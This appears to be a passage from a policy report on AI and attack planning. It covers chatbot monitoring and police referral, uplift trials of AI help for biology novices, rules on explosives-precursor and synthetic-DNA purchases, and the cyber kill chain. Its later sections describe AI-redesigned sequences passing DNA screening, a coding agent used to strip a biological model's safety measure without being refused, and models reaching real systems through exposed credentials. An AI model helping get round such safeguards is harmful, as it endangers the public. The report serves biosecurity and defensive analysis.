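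A company also does not have to find every plotter for monitoring to be useful. In the invented plot, it would have to refer about one in five, or 23 of the 120, to make up for what friends and neighbours no longer see. Reviewers could therefore drop 85 of the 108 plotters whom the first detector flagged and still leave defenders about where they were before AI. This means the company could set a high threshold for referral, but that would be very hard to defend in public because after a shooting people judge the company by the case it dropped, as OpenAI has found.

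Better evidence would help more than adding reviewers. A long run of refused requests, like the one in GAO's tests, would be easier to judge than a single message. OpenAI says its reviewers already look at patterns over time.

### Objections to monitoring

Canada's earlier online-harms bills dealt mainly with social media. The Logic points out that chatbot conversations are much more intimate than social media posts. In the invented example, a stranger reads the private chats of 120,000 people who have done nothing wrong, and most of them never find out. OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules make abuse less likely, but somebody still reads the chats, and a user who would never have agreed to that may consider the reading itself harmful.

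The law could make this worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. A company that risks a large fine for missing an attack but nothing for a needless referral will refer more people.

Laidlaw favours a narrow reporting duty. She told the Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", and paNOW reports her view that the law should protect users' privacy but require companies to tell the police when they have deep concerns about a threat to safety. Such a law would probably have covered Tumbler Ridge, where employees had such concerns. It would do less to prevent over-reporting in ambiguous cases, since a company could expect a court to judge its level of concern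 later. Requiring companies to publish how many of their referrals came to nothing would put some pressure on them not to over-report.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official review of the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The Charter permits reasonable limits on both, so the argument is mostly about how much monitoring a given gain in safety justifies. That is hard to settle while nobody outside the companies knows how often their referrals to police are right.

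Monitoring may also frighten off people who would benefit from talking. Someone with violent thoughts who expects a visit from the police may keep quiet, and ChatGPT cannot then direct them to a crisis line. Plotters who are put off might move to a tool that nobody monitors. The size of the effect is unknown, because anyone who went quiet is missing from the record. The known cases offer some reassurance, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after a ban and the farmer kept writing for two months, but these people came to public attention because they kept typing.

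A company can also alert people other than the police. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. This is less drastic than a police visit and suits cases below the threshold for a police referral. But it relies on relatives to act, and the families of the shooters Silver and colleagues studied had often already been worried.

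The farmer's lawyer raises a narrower objection about evidence. According to Rijo, he argues that chats alone cannot prove a crime and that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A referral does not have to prove anything, because its purpose is to get police to investigate. But the farmer spent 54 days in jail while they did, and his side of the conversation alone was a poor basis for holding him. With the replies, investigators could have seen whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he had been writing a story with it.

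## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices

Most of the attackers described so far used knives, guns, vehicles or homemade bombs. Chatbots could save them some reading, but their attacks took little skilled work. Biological weapons, which Aum Shinrikyo never got to work despite its resources, are a better test of whether AI can replace practice as well as reading.

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether living cells are healthy. Beginners traditionally learn these skills from someone working beside them. That person might also notice preparations for an attack, so a chatbot that taught the same skills could remove a chance to stop the attack as well as save time.

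*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" to mean AI help that improves what people can do in a laboratory, as distinct from what they know. Few researchers have tried to measure it, and only one trial has had more than a handful of participants.

### 153 novices and eight weeks

For that trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind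 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The five tasks together modelled viral reverse genetics (making a virus from a known genetic sequence) using low-risk materials. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The other two were RNA quantification and micropipetting, a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. Participants could not ask other people for help, in person or online. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

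Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives each task's success rate in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

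The researchers chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks.

Experts had expected a much bigger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, overestimating beginners in both groups with medians of 30% and 40%.

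Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks using only search engines, videos and published papers. More than half the group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Beginners can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge from videos and repeated attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

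### What nine finishers can show

The P value for the main result was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four. This does not prove that AI does not help, because only nine participants finished in total, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

The trial's results are compatible with a wide range of effects. Hong and colleagues report that AI could have cut a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. They had planned the trial around success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that it was too small to detect a much smaller difference. They estimate that it would have missed a true doubling of the odds 64% of the time and a tripling 27% of the time.

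The result rules out the large effect the forecasters expected. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer people in a group of 77 would finish only about once in a million trials. The result is consistent with true rates of up to about 13%.

Partial progress gives more information than completion rates, because even people who never finish a task may complete some of its steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, even if only slightly. The result on the 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who gives up early completes none of the later steps in that task, so a group that happens to start well tends to stay ahead.

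After the trial, the researchers chose to run another analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the results are also consistent with no benefit.

The average beginner may also be the wrong person to worry about, because a group planning an attack could give the laboratory work to its most capable member. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have finished. The actual figures were roughly two and three times as high, respectively, presumably because the same capable people tended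 to succeed at both.

### Time saved at the bench

On average, the AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner than the internet group (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the full core sequence. The AI group also submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so these times measure general efficiency better than the speed of any one task.

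In the invented plot, a single saving of six days would not hurt defenders much, although several could. If the attacker saved six days on the third step, which originally takes 14, the chance of timely detection would stay at 27% if monitors were as likely as before to notice that step, or fall to 24% if their chance of noticing it shrank with the time they had. Saving six days on the fourth step would still leave defenders ten days after an alarm at the end of the third, and the response takes seven.

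The Los Alamos pilot study is too small to add much evidence on speed. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, about three days to make bacteria produce a protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. For the internet-only group, the paper gives a total of three, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

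The observations from the pilot are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, but it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but users said its long answers slowed them down.

### Much larger gains on a computer

In two early tests, access to a chatbot also did not significantly improve people's written work on biological threats. OpenAI ran one test and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran the other (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

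By 2025 the models were much better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could do on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds.

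On three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. On most sets, the best AI model scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On one molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with AI scored 0.25. The novices were making the models' results worse, or at least failing to get the best results from them.

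The AI group's scores improved with more time on most problem sets, while the internet group's hardly changed. This suggests that novices without AI were stuck as well as slow. If the same is true of would-be attackers, the number of days AI saves them measures only part of its effect, because some would never have finished the reading without it.

AI did not help on one long virology problem, for which the researchers gave everyone the key published paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). This is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions, but it fits the idea that much of AI's help to beginners is in finding the right source.

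### Why the bench is different

A test question already contains some of an expert's understanding, because whoever wrote it knew which details mattered and used the correct terms. A beginner looking at a failed experiment has to work out what to ask, and often can't tell when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues note that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although that is an obvious way to ask about something one can't name. Participants who used AI heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used it less.

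Laboratory work also differs from a test of separate questions in that an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Participants in the trial had to succeed at several steps in a row to finish.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reasons to be cautious about blaming the low success rates on lack of practice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group did worse. Before the hands-on part, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, because the materials they requested included the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used an approach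 that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

About one person in five succeeded at the hands-on part by the original count, but as many as 41% may have by the new one. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 made wrong choices that could be made on a computer, and 17 had a workable approach but still failed. The wrong choices often involved bad advice from the AI models.

This affects how long the trial's result will hold, because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can give people practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose a workable approach were probably more capable than the rest.

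Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance would have helped in the cloning task, but 17 people failed despite having a workable approach, which suggests that it would not have been enough for everyone.

### Help for trained people

Critics often object that novice trials test the wrong people. Somebody who already works with viruses knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may have only one or two gaps in their knowledge. Trained people should also benefit from each new model before beginners do, so waiting for beginners to succeed in a trial means recognising the danger late. Past cases also support the objection. People with scientific degrees ran Aum's biological programme, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably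 sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more than complete novices. They think specialists will mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, AI would shorten the attack chains of specialists, who could already do the work without it. Specialists also have ordinary reasons to be in a laboratory and order supplies, so outsiders have less to notice.

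The direct evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's early test of GPT-4, AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among 50 experts and 0.25 points among 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and the other on catastrophic biological scenarios. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable. By mid-2026 researchers had published about eleven comparisons of people doing biology tasks with and without AI. Very few took place in a laboratory, and none of the laboratory comparisons tested experts.

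Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. So AI may help professionals, like novices, less with laboratory work than with work on paper, though professionals start from a much higher level.

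Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every trained biologist, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass death. The biologists are the bigger threat only if they are more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as novices. If novices succeeded 5% of the time, as in the trial, biologists could be at most 20 times as likely to succeed. But the 5% covers only the core tasks, in a laboratory somebody else had built and stocked. A novice's chance of completing a whole attack must be much lower. Nobody has measured how much lower, so it is hard to say which group deserves more attention.

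### Models change faster than trials

Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, according to one of the people who ran it, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The results appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, by which time every model in the trial was more than a year old.

METR suggests running in-depth trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies can run before each release. The main obstacles appear to be time and skilled staff rather than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as some well-known biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year, and few people can run such a trial well. Trials with teams of experts will be even harder, so METR recommends starting to pilot them now. It also warns against treating any single trial as conclusive, since participants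 may have been slow to learn how to use the models.

The six-monthly schedule works only if companies can act on a bad result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. METR also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, even though its own trial found little effect. Safeguards take months to build, and by the time a trial detects a large effect, people will have been using the model for a while.

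AI companies rarely ran trials of this kind themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a published trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan on paper.

Anthropic's assessments of its newer models are more worrying than the 2025 trial. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the public version has strong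 biology safeguards and only approved organisations can use the other. These assessments don't measure how many beginners would succeed with the models, or how much sooner, but they suggest that repeating the trial with current models would be worth the money.

Recent benchmarks show where the models remain weak. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria were based on what each laboratory had decided, so an equally sensible alternative could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it without prompting. Giving such a hint takes expertise that beginners lack, which is another reason to expect trained people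 to benefit first. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that uses raw data, because the images in scientific papers are tidier than the ones scientists see every day.

The people who had predicted the trial's outcome became more cautious after they saw it. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these estimates before the reanalysis showed how much of the problem was bad advice, so the numbers may be too low. A repeat of the same size would be too small to reliably tell a success rate of 11% from one of 5%. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so.

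### Which steps got shorter

AI clearly speeds up finding and understanding information, and it seems to help beginners get started in the laboratory. Cell culture is the only hands-on task with reasonable evidence of a time saving. The trial found no saving for cloning, virus production or the full core sequence, though it could easily have missed a small one. The trial did not test whether AI shortens the time needed to get materials and set up a laboratory, which are steps where suppliers may be able to notice suspicious activity, for instance by screening DNA orders.

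After eight weeks, more than nine in ten participants had not finished the core tasks, even though everything they needed was already in the room. That is eight times the response time in the invented plot. If a novice tried something like this, a slow police response would be less of a problem than it was in Las Vegas, where the visible preparations lasted only days. Whether anybody noticed the work would matter more than how quickly police responded.

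The provider of a hosted model might detect an attack being prepared from the user's prompts. People in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, or almost 900 each over the whole trial. That is about three times as many as one company found when it reviewed GAO's test, and an attacker's prompts would arrive over weeks instead of hours. No provider can monitor the use of open-weight models. They are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, but one as good as those in the trial can probably be downloaded by now.

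It is hard to say how long the laboratory steps will stay slow. The result for cloning is probably out of date, because current models give better advice. The remaining delay comes from the need to practice. A chatbot can shorten that practice only somewhat, but automation could let an attacker avoid it. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that directs a robot to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work. Few beginners own such a robot, and anyone who rents time on one would have to send the instructions to a company, which could read them before the robot starts.

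## Checks on purchases of explosives ingredients and synthetic DNA

Even with a chatbot's advice, someone building a bomb still needs ingredients, and someone making a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA. Sellers can monitor both kinds of purchase, and in some places the law requires them to. Strom and colleagues found no foiled plot that first came to light through a report of stockpiling, but they studied only American plots through 2009, and the European Union (EU) has since given sellers much clearer duties.

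### Who may buy explosives ingredients in the EU

*Explosives precursors* are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into homemade explosives. EU Regulation 2019/1148 has applied to them since February 2021. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), members of the public may not buy, possess or use the restricted chemicals unless their country issues licences. Before granting one, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, and whether the applicant has criminal convictions. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists outright bans in 17 countries (including Norway, which applies the rules without being in the EU) and some form of licensing in eight.

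Businesses can still buy explosives ingredients, but the seller has to ask for proof of identity, the company's details and the intended use, judge whether that use fits the buyer's trade, and keep the answers for 18 months.

Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious purchase, or an attempt at one, within 24 hours. Each country must run a contact point that takes these reports day and night. Britain also requires people to tell the Home Office within 24 hours, according to the government's guidance, *Report suspicious chemical activity*.

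The EU's 24-hour reporting deadline starts when the seller begins to suspect the purchase. A shop could therefore still comply with the law if an assistant mentions an odd customer to the manager a week after the sale. Once made, the report should reach the police quickly, because most of the contact points on the Commission's list are police units. It can bypass most of the agencies that handled the Brazilian farmer's case.

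The rules' effectiveness is hard to judge because there seems to be no public count of the reports or of the plots they exposed. In June 2020 the Commission set up a programme to collect data on the Regulation's results. Its page on the rules names five attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, all after the EU adopted its first precursor regulation in 2013, so determined people could still get what they needed under the older rules. It is hard to estimate how many others gave up, because someone who drops the idea after failing to buy the ingredients leaves no record.

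The European Commission promised in its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025) to propose a revision of the Regulation in 2026. In February, its *ProtectEU* (2026) said the review was still under way, and no proposal seems to have followed. Ideally, the Commission would publish figures on how many reports led to an investigation alongside any proposal.

### The American programme that lapsed

Until July 2023, the United States had a chemical-security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered facilities rather than purchases. It let the Department of Homeland Security inspect security at places that used or stored dangerous chemicals. Those places also had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, as Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press.

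Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the programme openly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the Senate did not take up the bill before its recess. CISA, which ran the programme, says in its notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. It still offers advice to any site that wants it.

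The lapse therefore mostly weakens the defence against thieves and insiders. Someone buying a small amount in a shop would probably never have encountered the programme. AI has little to do with theft from a warehouse, but the loss of staff vetting matters more if AI helps trained people most.

### Reporting a buyer or refusing the sale

Suppose the attacker in the invented plot buys the ingredients at the end of the third step, 16 days before the attack. If the seller takes a full day to report the purchase and the police need another seven to act, the police have eight days to spare. If the attacker buys them at the end of the fourth step instead, the police are two days late.

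Real cases fall on both sides of that line. A report would have given the police months to act in Palm Springs but only days in Las Vegas.

A seller's refusal delays an attacker however fast the police are, because he has to find another source. Each further attempt gives another seller a chance to report him. If each seller had a one-in-five chance of doing so, three attempts would carry a 49% chance of at least one report. But a refusal also warns him, as suspending his chatbot account would. Completing the sale and reporting it quietly avoids warning him but lets him have the chemicals. The Regulation requires sellers to report a suspicious transaction and allows them to refuse it, so a seller who knows nothing else about the case has to make the difficult choice of whether to refuse.

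Sellers matter more if AI hides the planning. In the invented plot, they could make up for the hidden planning by reporting about one in five such buyers in time, the same share that a chatbot company would have to refer. This may be easier for sellers, because far fewer people buy restricted chemicals than use chatbots.

AI could also make it harder for sellers to spot attackers. Checks on business customers rely partly on the buyer's own description of the business and its reason for wanting the chemical, and AI makes a plausible description easy to write. It helps less with faking proof of identity or a company registration number, because sellers can check these against other records. Aum posed as a legitimate buyer without AI, using a front company to buy ingredients for its nerve agent. AI may let people with no organisation behind them use a weaker version of this deception, but there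 is no good evidence yet of how often it fools sellers.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA for research. Companies that make it can use software to compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, as The Scientist explains. They can also check who is buying and whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want the material. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

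*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA screening to 2002, when scientists built a virus chemically and private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse. Since then, the American government and private groups have developed it piecemeal, mostly in reaction to events. Some companies now screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, but The Counterfactual, a policy blog, calls compliance inconsistent.

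Nobody seems to have a reliable public estimate of what share of orders companies screen, and that share could matter more than the quality of the screening software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers with 80% of the market screen their orders and that screening catches 95% of dangerous ones. A buyer placing a dangerous order with a random seller would be caught 76% of the time, but one who knows which sellers don't screen would never be caught. Many attackers would not know this, so partial screening has some value. Still, nuclear engineers judge a system by its most vulnerable path, and by that standard screening is worth nothing until every seller does it, which explains why campaigners want a legal duty to screen as well as better software.

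Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-redesigned sequences could pass DNA screening software, and vendors then issued a fix. The fix helps only at companies that install it.

### The law on DNA orders in late 2026

The closest thing to an American rule on screening synthetic DNA orders is a 2024 White House framework. It requires scientists who spend federal life-sciences funds to buy from companies that follow it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Privately funded buyers can ignore the framework, as can companies that don't need federally funded customers.

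Even that rule is now in doubt. In May 2025 an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the deadline passed on 3 August without new guidance. Legis1 (2026) reported in July that the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the office had finished the revision.

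A bill in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, attributes the bill's bipartisan support to the alignment of economic and security interests. A California bill would set similar requirements in that state. Both bills were still proposals when The Scientist wrote about them.

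In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026), a repost of an article about the letter, reports that the heads of the major AI companies agree. Those companies have an obvious interest in putting the burden on someone else, but they may still be right about where a check would work best.

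Euronews (2026) reported that the EU had no law on purchases of synthetic DNA as of June 2026. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create an EU-wide framework and treat synthetic DNA and RNA as "biotechnology products of concern". The Commission argues that prevention is weaker and some companies are at a disadvantage because national rules differ and some countries have none. A company that pays staff to check customers has to compete with companies that don't, which may be why much of the industry wants a law.

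Britain has its own initiative, one of several that Hopkins (2026) discusses alongside the American efforts in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. But after the congressional bill appeared, The Counterfactual found no country that legally required DNA sellers to screen. So, at least in Europe, the duty to report is much firmer for explosives ingredients than for dangerous DNA. Hopkins thinks America could change this without a treaty. If foreign companies had to screen to sell to American laboratories, many would probably do it for all their customers. This would not affect companies that have no interest in the American market.

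### Coding agents and biological design

Biosecurity researchers used to separate the risk from chatbots, which made existing knowledge easier for beginners to use, from the risk from specialised biological models, which helped experts design something new. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, argues that coding agents blur this distinction. These AI systems, which write and run software over many steps, can operate a biological model for someone who lacks the skill, and may help people remove a model's safeguards or build new models.

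As a demonstration, one of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to partly undo a safety measure in a biological model. The work took a weekend and about $760. An expert had earlier needed several weeks for a similar task.

This is only loosely comparable to the compression that Singapore's minister described, because the engineer could use code that other scientists had published in the meantime, and there was no control group. The model's improvement on material outside its new training data was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from this model is low, because better models are already public. Still, they are convinced that the agent made the work easier, and it did most of the hard parts itself.

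The agent's provider could have noticed, but the engineer was never refused or asked about the purpose of the work. A safeguard that screens for dangerous biology questions may miss a request that looks like ordinary programming.

The effect of faster design depends on the bottleneck. Righetti and colleagues estimate that a leading protein model from 2021 cost about $1 million to train and might now cost as little as $50,000. The data used to train it cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to collect. If missing data holds up a harmful design, an agent that writes code in an afternoon saves very little time. They think data may well be a strong bottleneck but are unsure whether this is true of every problem, so they want tighter control of new datasets on dangerous viruses.

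They also conclude that governments should put more effort into physical checks such as DNA screening, which are harder for coding agents to get around. This seems right if other companies screen too. An agent can rephrase a failed request in seconds, while a buyer whose order fails has to approach another company and risk another report.

### When a DNA order falls

A DNA order usually comes before most of the laboratory work, so police have more time to act on it than on many purchases for a bomb. Eight weeks was too short for most novices in the Boston trial. If an attacker needed only that long after the DNA arrived, a report that took 30 days to reach the police would still leave the police 26 days to act. An expert would need less time, but a 24-hour reporting deadline is still less important here than getting every seller to check orders.

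Screening can't catch anyone who never places an order. Someone like the biodefence researcher suspected of the anthrax letters could also pass a customer check without lying.

That last gap may grow because laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot, and the Arms Control Association warns that current rules do not deal with them adequately. Someone with such a machine does not need to order DNA, so the only remaining chances to notice them are the sale of the machine and any checks built into it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 American framework calls for the machines' manufacturers to vet customers, keep records, report concerns and start screening sequences in October 2026. By then, it was unclear whether the framework still applied.

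## The stages of a cyberattack and what AI does to each

A chatbot can help with the reading for a bombing or laboratory work, but a person still has to do most of the practical work. The practical work of a computer intrusion is mostly typing commands, which an AI agent can do itself. An intruder also has little to buy that a seller could report. So if AI shortens any kind of attack, it should shorten cyberattacks.

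### The cyber kill chain

The usual way to describe an intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin. The paper divides an intrusion into seven stages, which together it calls a "kill chain", a term borrowed from the military.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses a target and learns about it.
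2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a harmful file or program.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the harmful code runs on the victim's computer.
5. Installation: the attacker leaves something behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the victim's computer connects back to the attacker, who can now direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, such as stealing data.

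Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because the attacker has to get through every stage. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting through each of the seven stages gets through all of them only 48% of the time. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, calls the paper's effect on defenders' thinking a "seismic shift". Hutchins and colleagues complain that before the paper, companies mostly responded after a break-in had succeeded, and so assumed that defenders always come too late.

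An attacker who fails once can try again, and the spies Lockheed Martin was worried about did, sometimes for years. Hutchins and colleagues think this repetition helps the defender. Intruders reuse their tools to save money, so each failed attempt shows the defender what to look for next time. In their example, a group attacks the same organisation in December, March and June. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover that the group has a previously unknown *exploit*, a way of taking advantage of a software flaw. In March the group changes how it prepares and delivers the attack and gets past the defences that worked in December, but it uses the same exploit, which the defenders now know about.

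The case for the defender depends on countermeasures arriving faster than attackers change their tools. AI could undermine it by speeding up those changes, even without beating any particular defence. Intruders reuse tools because new ones are expensive. If an agent can cheaply write new ones for every attempt, the defender learns much less from each failed attempt.

### Objections to the kill chain

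Critics often object that real intrusions don't follow the list. Someone who logs in with a stolen password has nothing to deliver or install, and so skips most of the middle stages. Someone moving through a large network may repeat the later stages on one machine after another. AI models also skip stages. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Even a filter that catches every harmful attachment would not stop an attacker who logs in with those credentials.

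Critics also say that the model focuses too much on the edge of the network. Hutchins and colleagues describe an intrusion as the breach of a "trusted boundary", and most of their stages cover crossing that boundary or keeping a foothold inside it. Moving from the first compromised computer to the ones the attacker is after is only part of the last stage. In a large organisation, this can be most of the attacker's work, and it gives defenders many of their chances to notice the intrusion.

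The interception window is also hard to measure because the victim can't see all seven stages. Weaponization happens on the attacker's own computers, and reconnaissance may leave only visits to a public website. If monitors had a 10% chance of noticing each of the seven stages, the chance of at least one alarm would be 52%. If only the last five stages were visible, it would be 41%, and the first alarm couldn't come before the attack reached the victim.

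### DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the seven stages to work out where AI would help attackers most. They argue that a high score on a hacking puzzle is of little use to defenders, because it doesn't show which part of a real attack has become easier.

They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. People had tried to use AI at every stage, asking for help with tasks such as researching targets, writing more persuasive messages and finding the sensitive documents in a large collection. The team used these records, along with reports of past intrusions, to choose seven typical attack chains that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, floods of traffic that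 knock a service offline, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

To find the bottlenecks, the team then asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts had to assume that a Google specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

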